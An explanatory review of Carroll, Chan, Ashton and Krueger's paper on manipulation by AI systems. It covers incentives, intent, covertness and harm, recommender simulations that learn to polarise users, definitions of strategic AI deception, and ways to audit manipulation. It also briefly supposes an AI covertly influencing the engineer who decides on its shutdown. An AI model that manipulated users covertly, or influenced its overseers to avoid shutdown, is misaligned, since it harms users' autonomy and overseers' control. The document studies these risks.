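# "Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems" by Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger (2023)

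## What does the paper ask, and what are its four axes?

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger, 2023) asks what it would mean for an AI system to manipulate its users when nobody designed it to, and how anyone could detect it. Manipulation is, roughly, influence on a person that is neither open persuasion with reasons nor outright force. The word usually brings to mind a manipulator who wants something, so it fits this case less well.

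Micah Carroll of the University of California, Berkeley, and Alan Chan of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, jointly led the work. Their co-authors were Henry Ashton and David Krueger of the University of Cambridge. The preprint and the published paper differ on a central point, the definition of manipulation. In the preprint, whose two versions date from 16 and 17 March 2023, they propose one. In the paper published on 30 October 2023, which they presented at EAAMO, a conference on algorithms and equity, they propose none and instead describe the difficulties with each candidate ingredient of a definition.

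Carroll et al. focus on manipulation by AI systems themselves because these systems increasingly show abilities that their designers neither foresaw nor intended. They leave aside people's use of AI to manipulate others, as in disinformation campaigns, though they don't consider it unimportant. They add that describing a system as manipulative does not relieve its designers of responsibility for the manipulation.

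They describe two ways manipulation could arise without anyone planning it. First, a language model learns to produce text by imitating human writing, some of which is manipulative, so it can pick up manipulative tactics. Second, training can reward a system for results that manipulation helps it achieve. Suppose a company trains a recommender system, the software that chooses which posts or videos a user sees, to maximise watch time. The system might steer a user into a ten-part series that the user feels compelled to finish after sinking hours into it, whether or not the series is any good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots to produce outputs that people rate highly, creates a similar incentive, because a model can raise its ratings by manipulating the raters as well as by giving better answers.

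Carroll et al. sort possible definitions of manipulation along four axes. A behaviour is *incentivised* if it increases a system's reward in training or reduces its loss (the measure of error). A system *intends* a behaviour, in their sense, if an observer can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective. *Covertness* is how unaware a person is of the way the system is trying to change them. *Harm* is how much worse off the influence leaves the person, by a standard that somebody has to choose. The preprint's definition used only the first three axes.

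### Incentives

Some philosophical accounts of manipulation require that the manipulator gain something by it. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, apply this requirement to AI systems that act only by producing text. On their definition, an agent's communication is manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the agent, and does so for one of three reasons: the agent has bypassed the person's rational deliberation, the person has adopted a faulty mental state, or the agent would make the person worse off for not complying. The definition does not require intent. The benefit requirement is meant to separate manipulation from mere error. It is easier to apply to software than to people, because engineers can usually look up the objective on which they trained a model, whereas what a human manipulator gains is often unclear.

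The standard tool for finding such benefits is the causal influence diagram, as developed in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). It has separate kinds of node for the system's decisions, the relevant variables in the world, and the reward, with arrows showing what influences what. A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable when influencing that variable is a means to reward. In the formal test, the system already behaves optimally. One variable, such as the user's opinions, is given the value it would have had under some other decision, while everything else follows from the decision actually made. The system has the incentive if this changes the expected reward for every optimal way of behaving.

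Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits such an incentive exactly when a directed path leads from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. "Admits" means that some set of numbers compatible with the diagram would produce the incentive. The real numbers may not produce it, and the path doesn't measure its strength. The preprint's claim that the incentive exists whenever there is such a path is therefore too strong.

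In a recommender, the path is easy to find. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks. Opinions need their own node because clicks do not reveal them. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The system has identical records of the two, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The system can change whatever differs between them without representing it.

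A small calculation illustrates why a long horizon makes changing the user worthwhile. One of Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated users starts out clicking on a left-wing article with probability 0.40 and on a right-wing one with probability 0.10. Suppose that a single right-wing article annoys this user enough to raise the probability of a click on the next left-wing article to 0.75, the maximum in their simulation.

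| Recommendations | Expected clicks, step 1 | Expected clicks, step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then left | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Right, then left | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

A system that counts only the next click shows the left-wing article, which has a click probability of 0.40 rather than 0.10. A system that adds up both steps gets more clicks by provoking the user first, because it loses 0.30 expected clicks now and gains 0.35 later. If it values a later click at less than about 86 percent of a present one, it shows the left-wing article instead. The horizon matters even more when the user is harder to influence. If the provocation raises the probability only from 0.40 to 0.45, the system needs six later recommendations to recover the loss and a seventh to come out ahead. A system that plans over hundreds of steps can therefore gain clicks from changes that are too small to make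 up for the initial loss over two steps.

In the full simulation, Kasirzadeh and Evans gave the system thirty recommendations per user and trained it with Q-learning, a standard method for learning the long-run value of each action. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their leanings, then mainly showed them right-wing articles despite the poor click rate, and in the second half showed them left-wing ones to get clicks. With right-wing users it did the reverse. It left centrists alone because its recommendations could not polarise them. A crude comparison policy, which tried sources at random for ten steps and then stuck with the best, earned similar rewards, yet repeated training runs kept arriving at the polarising strategy. This is decent evidence that an ordinary learning algorithm will find a way to polarise users for clicks if one exists.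 It doesn't show that one exists in real feeds, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users.

A short horizon reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, point out that people read a post before they decide whether to like it. Even a system that optimizes for a single reaction can therefore benefit from influencing the reader's mood during that interaction.

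Carroll and colleagues distinguish removing an unwanted incentive from hiding it. A designer can remove the incentive by taking away the system's power to influence the person, or by changing the reward so that influencing the person no longer increases it. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the user's original preferences predicts, so that the user's actual opinions don't affect the reward. But that model becomes outdated, and Kasirzadeh and Evans object that a user who develops an interest in politics for her own reasons would still see hardly any political content.

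Hiding an incentive leaves it in the world but keeps the system from acting on it, for instance by giving the system a false picture in which its outputs have no effect on the user. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines how fragile this can be. In one test, a prediction task, the most accurate guess is always zero, but guessing above 0.5 on one quantity makes another easier to predict later. Learners given plain training did not exploit this. The researchers then added an outer loop that ran several learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Because the loop selected on later performance, it could favour learners that had made their own future predictions easier, and learners often came to guess above 0.5 even though the performance measure had not changed. In a simulated news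 recommender, adding the same loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Rotating the learners through different environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier outputs, fixed the problem in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

The line between removing an incentive and hiding it is not always clear. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for them and easy to damage them on purpose. They train a system to maximise only the part of its effect on reward that does not pass through the delicate parts. They describe this as removing the incentive, whereas the preprint classes it as hiding. Hiding seems the better description of the environment, because the path from posts through beliefs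 to clicks remains intact. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the system may still change people's beliefs systematically as a side effect. This is safe only if beliefs are robust to unintended influence, and they regard proving such robustness as an open problem.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* argues that an incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor necessary for a system to manipulate. It is not sufficient because a half-trained system may have every incentive to manipulate but not yet have learned how. It is not necessary because a system with random initial settings could happen to change people's beliefs reliably and covertly, though it has had no training and so has no reward for the behaviour to raise. That example is far-fetched, but the paper also describes manipulation learned by imitation, which provides a more ordinary one. A language model trained only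 to predict text gains nothing in training when a reader changes her mind, but it may still reproduce a manipulator's tactics.

The authors also have doubts about the diagrams, because it can be ambiguous which variables in a real training set-up should be nodes. A system might even act on an aspect of a person's mental state that psychology has no concept for yet, and then no diagram that people draw would include it.

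### Covertness

The idea that manipulation is hidden comes from philosophy, where Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum give it an influential defence. They argue that manipulating people means influencing them in a way they are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. This explains why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy, because people cannot consent to or resist an influence they do not notice. Carroll and his co-authors adopt this idea, but specify that the person must be unaware of the *specific way* in which the system is trying to change them. A feed's influence can therefore still be hidden from someone who knows in general that the feed is personalised.

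Hidden influence is just one of several accounts of manipulation. Robert Noggle sorts most of them into three families in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The hidden-influence view is one of several that hold that manipulation *bypasses reason*. Read literally, that phrase covers little beyond hypnosis and the kind of subliminal advertising that probably never worked. But if it includes any non-rational influence, it covers far too much, such as dressing well for a job interview. Requiring the influence to be hidden is an attempt to find a reading between these two.

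A second family of accounts treats manipulation as *trickery*, in which the manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous. Deception is the special case in which the manipulator gets someone to believe something the manipulator thinks is false. Manipulation is broader, since it can rely entirely on true statements. In the preprint's example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane tells him about recent, real crashes.

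In the third family of accounts, manipulation is a form of *pressure*. Nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail make refusal unpleasant but fall short of coercion. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one way of manipulating people, not that all manipulation is pressure.

In the preprint, Carroll and colleagues made covertness a requirement for manipulation. They argued briefly that influence is persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents to it, and coercion if it succeeds despite the person's explicit refusal. This leaves manipulation as influence the person does not know about.

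Guilt trips are a problem for this argument. A mother sighs that she will just spend the holiday alone. Her son knows what she wants and how she is trying to get it, and he may resent it and still book the ticket. This is a standard example of manipulation, but it isn't covert. By the preprint's argument it should count as coercion, since the son did not assent. But elsewhere the preprint uses the philosopher Allen Wood's account, in which coercion leaves the victim a single acceptable option and relies on the victim rationally taking it. The son has other acceptable options, such as staying at home and feeling bad. The three-way division therefore has no place for influence that people recognise, do not welcome and could still refuse.

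Defenders of covertness can reply that the *intention* is hidden even where the influence is not. That fits Iago, but not a teenager nagging for a new phone, whose intention is obvious. A better reply uses the requirement about specific ways. The son knows that his mother is making him feel guilty, but perhaps he doesn't see that the guilt is out of proportion, so part of the influence is hidden from him. Some guilt trips may therefore count as covert, but this reply does little for nagging or peer pressure, which work on people who see through them completely.

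These cases matter for AI because a chatbot can use all of these tactics openly. Kenton and colleagues include guilt-tripping and an agent's threat to withdraw its company among their examples, and their definition covers both because it joins the three families with an "or". They acknowledge that it also covers frightening pictures on cigarette packets, jokes that depend on a moment's false belief, and stories with a twist, although they suggest that some entertainment might be excluded if the agent makes clear that it is entertainment. They accept this breadth on security grounds, preferring to know about every such influence and decide afterwards which ones to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises a more theoretical objection to such definitions, which is that an "or" does not explain what trickery and pressure have in common.

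Carroll et al. worry that covertness is hard to establish in practice. Asking users whether they noticed the influence is unreliable, because users are often wrong about how a system works and because being asked can prompt them to say yes. The designers may not understand the system's strategy either. The condition is also almost too easy to meet, because recommendations have become so normal that people stop noticing them, and much of what AI systems already do may count as covert for that reason alone.

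### Harm

Carroll et al. hesitate to make harm part of the definition of manipulation, even though "manipulative" is a criticism. When a country switches from a system in which people must sign up as organ donors to one in which they are donors unless they opt out, registrations rise greatly because people tend to leave defaults alone. Many would call this change both manipulative and beneficial. One could argue that it still harms people by overriding their deliberation, but then "harm" means damage to autonomy and no longer adds a separate test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers defend the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, because even well-meant manipulation can seem objectionable.

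Someone also has to judge which changes are for the worse. Carroll et al. cite a definition on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this definition requires estimating how she would have changed without the system and judging which outcome is better. If a news feed moves a reader to the left or right, whether it has harmed her is a political question. In the preprint, they conclude that harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, and note that political and commercial advertising may plausibly threaten autonomy even if it does no harm that anyone can measure at the time.

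Counting all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid such judgments, but according to the preprint, this rule is too broad. Kasirzadeh and Evans come close to it with their notion of user tampering, which requires only that the system have an instrumental goal of affecting the user's opinions, in any direction. The preprint's counterexample is a reinforcement learning system that tutors students in mathematics by choosing the order of their exercises. It has an incentive to change what the students believe, and it would be useless without that incentive. People can also consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender to get them to study more mathematics.

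The tutor is also a hard case for covertness. A student who signs up for the course agrees to learn mathematics, but she probably doesn't know that the system gives her two easy problems after a hard one to keep up her confidence. Under the authors' definition, she would have to know about that specific method for the influence to be open, so a strict reading makes even a good tutor covert. If her general consent to the course is enough, then a user's general consent to a personalised feed might also make the recommender's influence open. The authors do not say how detailed the knowledge has to be.

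They do see a use for the broad rule where the stakes are high and the system has a lot of freedom to act. In those cases, missing real manipulation is worse than forbidding some harmless influence, so a regulator or designer might reasonably treat all intentional influence as suspect.

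## Can a system without a mind intend to manipulate?

A system with an incentive to change people may never act on it, for instance because training produces another strategy that works well enough. Carroll and colleagues use the term "intent" to distinguish systems that reliably act on the incentive from those that influence someone by accident.

Carroll et al. define intent so that a system has it if the system "can be understood as" reasoning or planning towards an objective. A system can meet this definition without being conscious, and they state that they are making no claim about minds or moral status. Ascribing intent to a system also does not excuse its designers.

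Philosophers disagree about how much intention manipulation requires, even between people. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Marcia Baron requires only that the manipulator intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about the means; he need not be aware of intending to manipulate. A salesman who says whatever closes the deal would count as a manipulator on her view, even if he has never thought of himself as one.

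Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, calls manipulation "careless influence", but his account still requires the manipulator to have an aim. The manipulator aims for someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. He need not intend to hide anything. A car salesman may even care whether the buyer has good reasons to buy the car, but he still manipulates her if he would have used the same pitch whether or not it revealed those reasons.

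Klenk suspects that machines can hardly avoid careless influence, because most of them cannot grasp what causes what, let alone what is a reason for what. That would make the category very wide, and it would probably include the mathematics tutor that orders exercises by their effect on results. Klenk can accept this, since he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition. But in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024) he criticises the broad definition in *Alignment of Language Agents* because it could place too many requirements on designers, and his own account seems open to the same objection.

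All of these accounts require the manipulator to have an aim, so to apply any of them to a recommender, we have to say what it would mean for a recommender to have one.

### Three tests of intent

Suppose a recommender trained to maximise watch time chooses between an infuriating political video and a cookery video. The political video agitates users, who then keep scrolling. The invented minutes below illustrate two ways the recommender could arrive at the same choice. In the mood-driven case, users dislike the video itself but scroll for a long time afterwards. In the appeal-driven case, they watch the video with interest, and the agitation adds little to their watch time.

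| Case | Infuriating video | Cookery video | Cookery video, if the user were already agitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood-driven | 4 + 10 = 14 | 6 | 6 + 10 = 16 |
| Appeal-driven | 12 + 2 = 14 | 6 | 6 + 2 = 8 |

The recommender shows the infuriating video in both cases. Carroll et al. review three ways to test whether it intends the effect on the user.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) tests for intention using the agent's own probabilities and preferences. As the published paper summarises it, an agent intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to turn out better. The recommender meets these conditions in both cases. This establishes only that it did not show the video by accident, and leaves open whether it intended to agitate anyone.

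Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have a separate definition of intended outcomes, which the published paper does not describe. Roughly, an agent intends to affect something if some other action would have been at least as good had that effect already been secured. The last column of the table applies this idea. In the mood-driven case, if the user were already agitated, the cookery video would do better than the infuriating one, by 16 minutes to 14, so the recommender showed the infuriating video in order to agitate the user. In the appeal-driven case, the recommender would still choose the infuriating video, so the agitation is a side effect.

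The second verdict reverses if the model of the appeal-driven case represents the video's own 12 minutes as a separate variable. The full definition looks for the smallest *set* of effects that, if guaranteed anyway, would remove the agent's reason to act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner need this for agents with several aims, such as a man who plants a bomb to kill two people and would still plant it if one of them were certain to die anyway. In the appeal-driven case, guaranteeing the agitation alone brings the cookery video to 8 minutes, and guaranteeing the 12 minutes alone brings it to 12. Only guaranteeing both brings it to 14, level with the agitating video. Both effects therefore belong to the smallest set, so under this definition the recommender intends to agitate its users, even though the agitation adds only two minutes.

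Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that what an agent intends depends on which variables the causal model uses. In one of their examples, someone diverts a runaway trolley into a man whose body will stop it before it kills five others. The agent intends the man's death if the model treats his being hit and his dying as one variable, but not if it treats them as two. A company defending its recommender could likewise choose a model in which the agitation is incidental.

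This test requires the recommender's utility function, which its engineers know, and its beliefs about how videos affect moods and how moods affect watching. The recommender may have no explicit beliefs of that kind.

Hal Ashton, one of the authors of *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, had earlier derived a test from criminal law. According to Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, a system directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

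- It could have acted otherwise.
- It can observe or infer the result.
- By its own estimate, its action can cause the result.
- It aims at the result, either explicitly or implicitly.

The published paper's last condition is that the result is *beneficial* for the system, but Ashton's wording is about aims. The difference matters because people intend many things that bring them no benefit in themselves. In an English case that Ashton cites, a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, and the court found that he had still intended to corrupt a public official. Ashton therefore counts the necessary means to an intended end as intended too.

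A system has an *implicit* aim to cause a result whenever it had an alternative that it estimated was less likely to cause that result. The cookery video is such an alternative. So if the recommender can infer users' moods and foresees its effect on them, it intends to agitate them in both cases, even where the agitation contributes almost nothing. Ashton considers whether this clause is too strong and replies that courts reason the same way, for example that someone who knowingly fires a loaded gun at another person's head can hardly deny aiming to harm him. The clause seems to blur Ashton's own distinction between direct intent and *oblique* intent, which covers side effects that the agent knows will almost certainly follow. The standard example is a man who blows up a plane for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will die. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent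 to include oblique intent* (2021) proposes a way to cover such side effects in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework.

Foresight is the harder condition to establish. Many reinforcement learning systems are *model-free*, meaning they learn how much reward each action tends to bring without predicting what happens between the action and the reward. Ashton says that such systems may not explicitly predict the results of their actions, although they plan implicitly, because later rewards feed back into their estimates. A model-free recommender could therefore reliably agitate users without estimating anyone's mood. On a strict reading of Ashton's conditions, it would not intend to agitate them, even though Carroll and colleagues introduced intent as a way to identify just this kind of system.

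A recommender that does make predictions may not predict moods. It might track a single quantity that mixes irritation, tiredness and the time of day, because that mixture predicts scrolling. Carroll and colleagues describe this as a difference in *ontology*, the set of things that a model treats as existing. A system's planning might not look like planning to influence a mental state, even if it influences one. Translating its concepts into human ones might take too much computation or be impossible.

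The third test largely avoids these problems because it relies on what the system does when circumstances change. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent, roughly, if changing the effects of its actions would change its behaviour. Carroll et al. propose using this idea to detect intent, since a system that changes its behaviour to keep or increase its influence on a person seems to be planning that influence.

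One could apply this to the recommender by retraining it on simulated users who don't scroll for longer when agitated. In the mood-driven case, the infuriating video is now worth only 4 minutes, so a system that follows its incentives switches to the cookery video. In the appeal-driven case, the infuriating video is still worth 12, so the system keeps recommending it. A more demanding variant would make sad videos, instead of infuriating ones, lead to long scrolling. If the recommender then switched to sad videos, it would be hard to explain its earlier choices as only a tendency to pick political content.

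This test requires control over the system's training but no access to its predictions. A deployed recommender whose parameters no longer change cannot respond to a new situation it cannot detect. It can adapt to one only through further training, so a positive result may reflect the training process more than the finished system.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises two objections to Kenton and colleagues' method. First, the method relies on extra "mechanism" variables, which represent how the ordinary variables in a model behave. In one example, it finds an agent when the model includes these variables but not when they are left out, although the two models are essentially the same. Second, the method assumes that the modeller already knows which variables represent the agent's utility. The 2024 paper instead proposes a continuous measure, based on how well one can predict a system's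 behaviour by assuming it is pursuing a goal. This seems to suit half-trained systems better, since they may pursue an incentive only some of the time, but someone would still have to decide how much goal-directedness counts as intent.

### The as-if definition

The preprint's definition of manipulation is meant not to depend on facts about a system's internals. Under this definition, a system manipulates if it acts *as if* it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. A language model that has learned a manipulator's tactics by imitation can therefore count as manipulating, whether or not it plans internally.

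"Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems" tests its definition on six cases. Two involve lookup tables, which are fixed lists that assign an output to every input and obviously do no reasoning. The paper counts a lookup table that covertly influences everyone who uses it as manipulative, but says that one that influences a particular person in a particular setting probably isn't.

Both tables work in the same way inside, so the difference must lie in the pattern of their outputs. The hypothesis that the table is trying to change people explains much of what the first table does, but only a single entry in the second, which may be there by chance. This is a reasonable way to separate systematic influence from accidents, but the number of victims is a poor guide to whether influence is systematic. An AI system might try to influence only the engineer who decides whether to shut it down.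 That influence would be systematic if the system would find another approach had the engineer reacted differently, and a record of one conversation may not be enough to establish this.

Carroll et al. also found a more basic problem, which is that every system acts as if it were pursuing some objective. For any behaviour *x*, one can write down an objective *f* with *f(x)* = 1 and *f(y)* = 0 for every other behaviour *y*, and *x* is optimal for that objective. This applies even to the second lookup table and to a system that produces random text. An "as if" criterion therefore excludes no system unless it restricts which objectives count.

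They suggest allowing only objectives that are simpler than the behaviour they are supposed to explain. This rules out the trivial objective, because stating *f* requires a full description of *x*. It also classifies the two lookup tables correctly. "Change everyone's mind about this product" is much shorter than a list of a million tailored replies, while "change Alice's mind on Tuesday evening" is hardly shorter than the one reply it explains.

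Simplicity is hard to define, though, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Also, predicting a particular video from the objective "maximise watch time" requires an account of how people respond to videos, and that account may be longer than the list of recommendations. If the account counts towards the length, few objectives will be simple enough, but excluding it may let too many qualify.

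The repair also doesn't help to choose among the simple objectives that remain. "Agitate users" and "show videos that people find gripping" are about equally short, and both predict that the system will recommend the infuriating video. The recommendations and total watch times are identical in the mood-driven and appeal-driven cases, so an observer who sees only those can't tell which objective fits better. The observer would have to intervene, as in the test based on *Discovering Agents*, or examine the system's internals. The as-if definition lets an observer ascribe intent without knowing those internals, but doing so correctly still isn't easy.

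The published paper contains no such definition and gives no reason for the change. Carroll et al. instead argue that a definition of manipulation runs into difficulties whether or not it includes intent. If it does, somebody has to measure intent, and there is no agreement on how to do so or on how much of it is enough. That makes intent a difficult target for anyone trying to reduce manipulation.

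A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent covers too much. Learning systems *explore* by sometimes trying actions at random to see what happens. A recommender might by chance show someone a video that covertly harms her and also raises watch time. This is covert, harmful and incentivised, but the authors think it seems accidental because the system does not do it consistently. Ashton similarly argues that because a system explores to learn the results of its actions, it is difficult to say that it intends those results.

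The first showing was an accident, but if the video keeps her watching, the system learns from this and shows similar videos to others. The thousandth showing is then intended, with no obvious point at which intent began. A company that runs random trials on millions of people can foresee that some trials will go badly, so Baron's notion of recklessness seems to fit the company much better than the software.

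### Behavioural definitions and language models

Research on deception, which Carroll et al. treat as a special case of manipulation, raises the same question of whether behaviour is enough. In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) define belief and intention by what agents do, to avoid ascribing minds to AI systems. In their definition, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim was true and would have acted differently had it known the claim was false. They adapt Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for intention.

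In the main example from Ward and colleagues, an army is either strong or weak, and its enemy wants to attack only a weak one. Avoiding an attack is worth 2 to the army. A weak army also gains 1 if it retreats, but the enemy attacks armies that retreat, so the weak army pretends to be strong and defends. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the weak army would retreat and collect 3, so it defends to prevent the attack. This intention can be calculated because the payoffs are given. Ward and colleagues concede that in general it may be impossible to identify beliefs and intentions from behaviour.

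Two philosophical accounts from 2025 require even less. Tarsney calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move its audience further from what they would believe with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Dung says a system has a minimal capacity for deception if it causes false beliefs because they serve its goals, where "goals" are whatever helps an observer predict its behaviour.

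Thormann (2026), in the draft paper *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that such definitions do not reliably separate deception from error. He imagines a language model trained on forum posts whose writers wrongly insist that there is a seahorse emoji. The model represents the claim as true, tells a user so and supports it with a link. The answer is deceptive by Tarsney's definition. By Dung's, it shows a capacity for deception if the model's goal is to please users and convincing them serves that goal. Yet the model has only passed on its own mistake. Thormann grants that neither philosopher was trying to define *strategic* deception, so the example mainly shows that their definitions don't work for strategic deception.

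His alternative uses simplified versions of belief and desire, which are internal states that exist because they were useful in training or because a designer put them there. Together they cause behaviour that tends to bring about the desired thing if the believed thing is true. They must be separable, so that the same belief with a different desire leads to different behaviour, and vice versa. A thermostat with an adjustable target has both, in a very limited way. A system deceives strategically if it causes someone to believe a falsehood that it represents as false, because it "desires" that the person believe it and "believes" that its behaviour will have that effect.

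Manipulation need not involve falsehoods, so this definition does not cover the recommender, but one could adapt it by replacing the false belief with a mood. The recommender might then fail the separability condition. Under that condition, a thermostat permanently fixed at 20 degrees would seem to have no desires, because it could never have a different one. The same may be true of a recommender with a built-in goal of maximizing watch time, unless it forms different intermediate goals for different users. It would be odd if a system did not count as intending to manipulate because it could only ever have one goal.

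Tarsney argues for ignoring internal states because a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Thormann agrees about the danger but thinks they help predict it. A system that tracks what its listener believes can tailor its falsehoods to each person, whereas one with a fixed habit cannot. Skilled deception may also look exactly like honesty from the outside.

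Tarsney is right about the victims, since an agitated viewer is no better off if the recommender was unaware of its effect on her. The recommender's internals matter more to someone trying to fix it. If engineers block infuriating videos, a recommender with a fixed habit of showing them stops agitating people, while one that pursues agitation looks for another way to produce it.

Thormann proposes testing language models by finding the internal activity that represents a listener coming to believe something false, suppressing it, and seeing whether the model becomes worse at deceiving. He thinks existing evidence does not show that such representations drive what models say.

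## How could manipulation by an AI system be measured?

Carroll and colleagues sort possible studies of manipulation into four designs, based on whether the AI system is a deployed product or a simulation and whether its users are real or simulated.

- In a *live audit*, researchers study a deployed system and its actual users.
- In a *sock-puppet audit*, they run fake accounts on a deployed system and record how it treats them.
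- In a *lab-based user study*, people interact with a system that the researchers have set up for the experiment.
- In a *lab simulation study*, software plays both the system and the users.

The published paper lists ten challenges and rates how difficult each is for each design. A dash means the challenge does not arise.

| Challenge | Live audit | Sock-puppet audit | Lab user study | Lab simulation |
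|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Low | High | High | High |
| Ethics | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Access to systems and data | High | High | – | – |
| Legal risk | Medium | High | – | – |
| Need for a large sample | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Need for a long study | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Measuring changes in users | High | Low | High | Low |
| Designing what users see | – | – | High | Medium |
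| Choosing a baseline | High | – | High | – |
| Separating manipulation from other influence | High | – | High | – |

Simulations are cheap and raise few ethical problems, and researchers can read a simulated user's preferences directly from the code. But building a simulated user requires a model of how people's preferences change, which nobody understands well. A live audit of a real system doesn't need such a model, but it usually needs help from a company that has little reason to invite scrutiny. Twitter, for example, published parts of its recommendation algorithm but not the weights of its trained models, which auditors would need most. Researchers can audit a platform without the company's help by using sock puppets, which are fake user accounts they control, but this typically breaches the platform's terms of use and puts them at risk of a lawsuit. Lab studies with people raise an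 ethical problem because the researchers have to manipulate the participants themselves.

The dashes for baselines seem to rate simulations too favorably. A researcher can rerun a simulated user without the recommender, which is impossible with a person, but still has to decide what "without the recommender" means.

### Choosing a baseline

Suppose a woman becomes more hostile to a political party during a month of using a news feed. The feed may not be responsible, because an election campaign was also under way. To isolate the feed's influence, researchers would have to compare her views with those she would have held without it, which nobody can observe. With many users, they can randomly assign some to an alternative and compare the averages. But they have to choose the alternative, and Carroll and colleagues list several: random recommendations, posts in reverse chronological order,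 a competitor's recommender, or no platform.

The choice can reverse the conclusion. In this invented example, the woman's hostility rises from 40 to 46, on a scale from 0 to 100, after a month with the recommender.

| Baseline | Hostility under the baseline | Apparent effect of the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Her initial state | 40 | +6 |
| A month of random posts | 52 | −6 |
| A month without the platform | 43 | +3 |

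The recommender made her more hostile than she was initially, but less hostile than random posts would have made her. The result depends on the baseline, even though she and the recommender are the same in every row.

The initial state is the easiest baseline to use, since it only requires measuring people beforehand. But comparing people with their initial state counts every change as the system's influence, including changes caused by what they learned from the news. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, call this baseline "very crude" and point out that a recommender trained only to satisfy it would act to keep people's preferences static.

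One proposal is to compare users' preferences under a recommender with the preferences they would have after "natural shifts". Ideally, these are the changes a user would go through if she could see and process all the available content without a recommender selecting it. No user can do this, so the method approximates natural shifts by simulating a recommender that picks items at random. It then takes the items that a user chose under the actual recommender and estimates how engaging she would have found them if her preferences had shifted naturally. If *x* is the chosen item at each step, *u* the user's preferences under the recommender and *s* her preferences under the baseline of random items, the measure is the expected sum of *x·u* − *x·s* over all steps. A large gap suggests that the recommender is satisfying tastes that it created.

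Researchers tested the idea on simulated users who were easier to engage if they had certain preferences. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users towards those preferences. It scored 7.49 for engagement by the users' current preferences but −1.09 by their natural ones. When the researchers added both baselines to its reward, the score by natural preferences rose to 4.57, while the score by current preferences fell to 5.28. The researchers call this loss of engagement slight, but a company would notice a drop of about 30 percent.

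A company would also have to estimate natural shifts from a learned model of its users. The model in this experiment ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the manipulative one's score under natural preferences, at 2.05 instead of the true −1.09.

Random recommendations aren't a neutral baseline either. In a simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, where users become more interested in whatever they see, even a random recommender made their preferences drift. If users would move to the right politically on a random feed, this method treats that move as the one to preserve.

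Farquhar and colleagues need a baseline for another purpose. Their training method ignores the system's effect on the "delicate" parts of a user's state, so the reward calculation must use a substitute value for those parts. They suggest using the state expected under a trusted default policy, the state predicted by a simple rule, or the initial state. In the simulated recommender, all three slowed the drift by similar amounts without much loss of accuracy.

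Someone still has to decide which parts are delicate. In that simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but not their loyalty (how often they came back), because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. A critic worried about compulsive use would probably want to protect loyalty too.

### Asking users how they want to change

None of these baselines accounts for whether the user welcomes the change. A user might be glad that a recommender introduced her to classical music, even though she would never have found it on a random feed. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that telling welcome shifts from unwelcome ones requires knowing the user's meta-preferences, which are her preferences about what to prefer.

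Carroll and colleagues find it promising to ask users about their own preferences. For example, Facebook could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month and have the recommender take the answer into account. It could also ask them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed.

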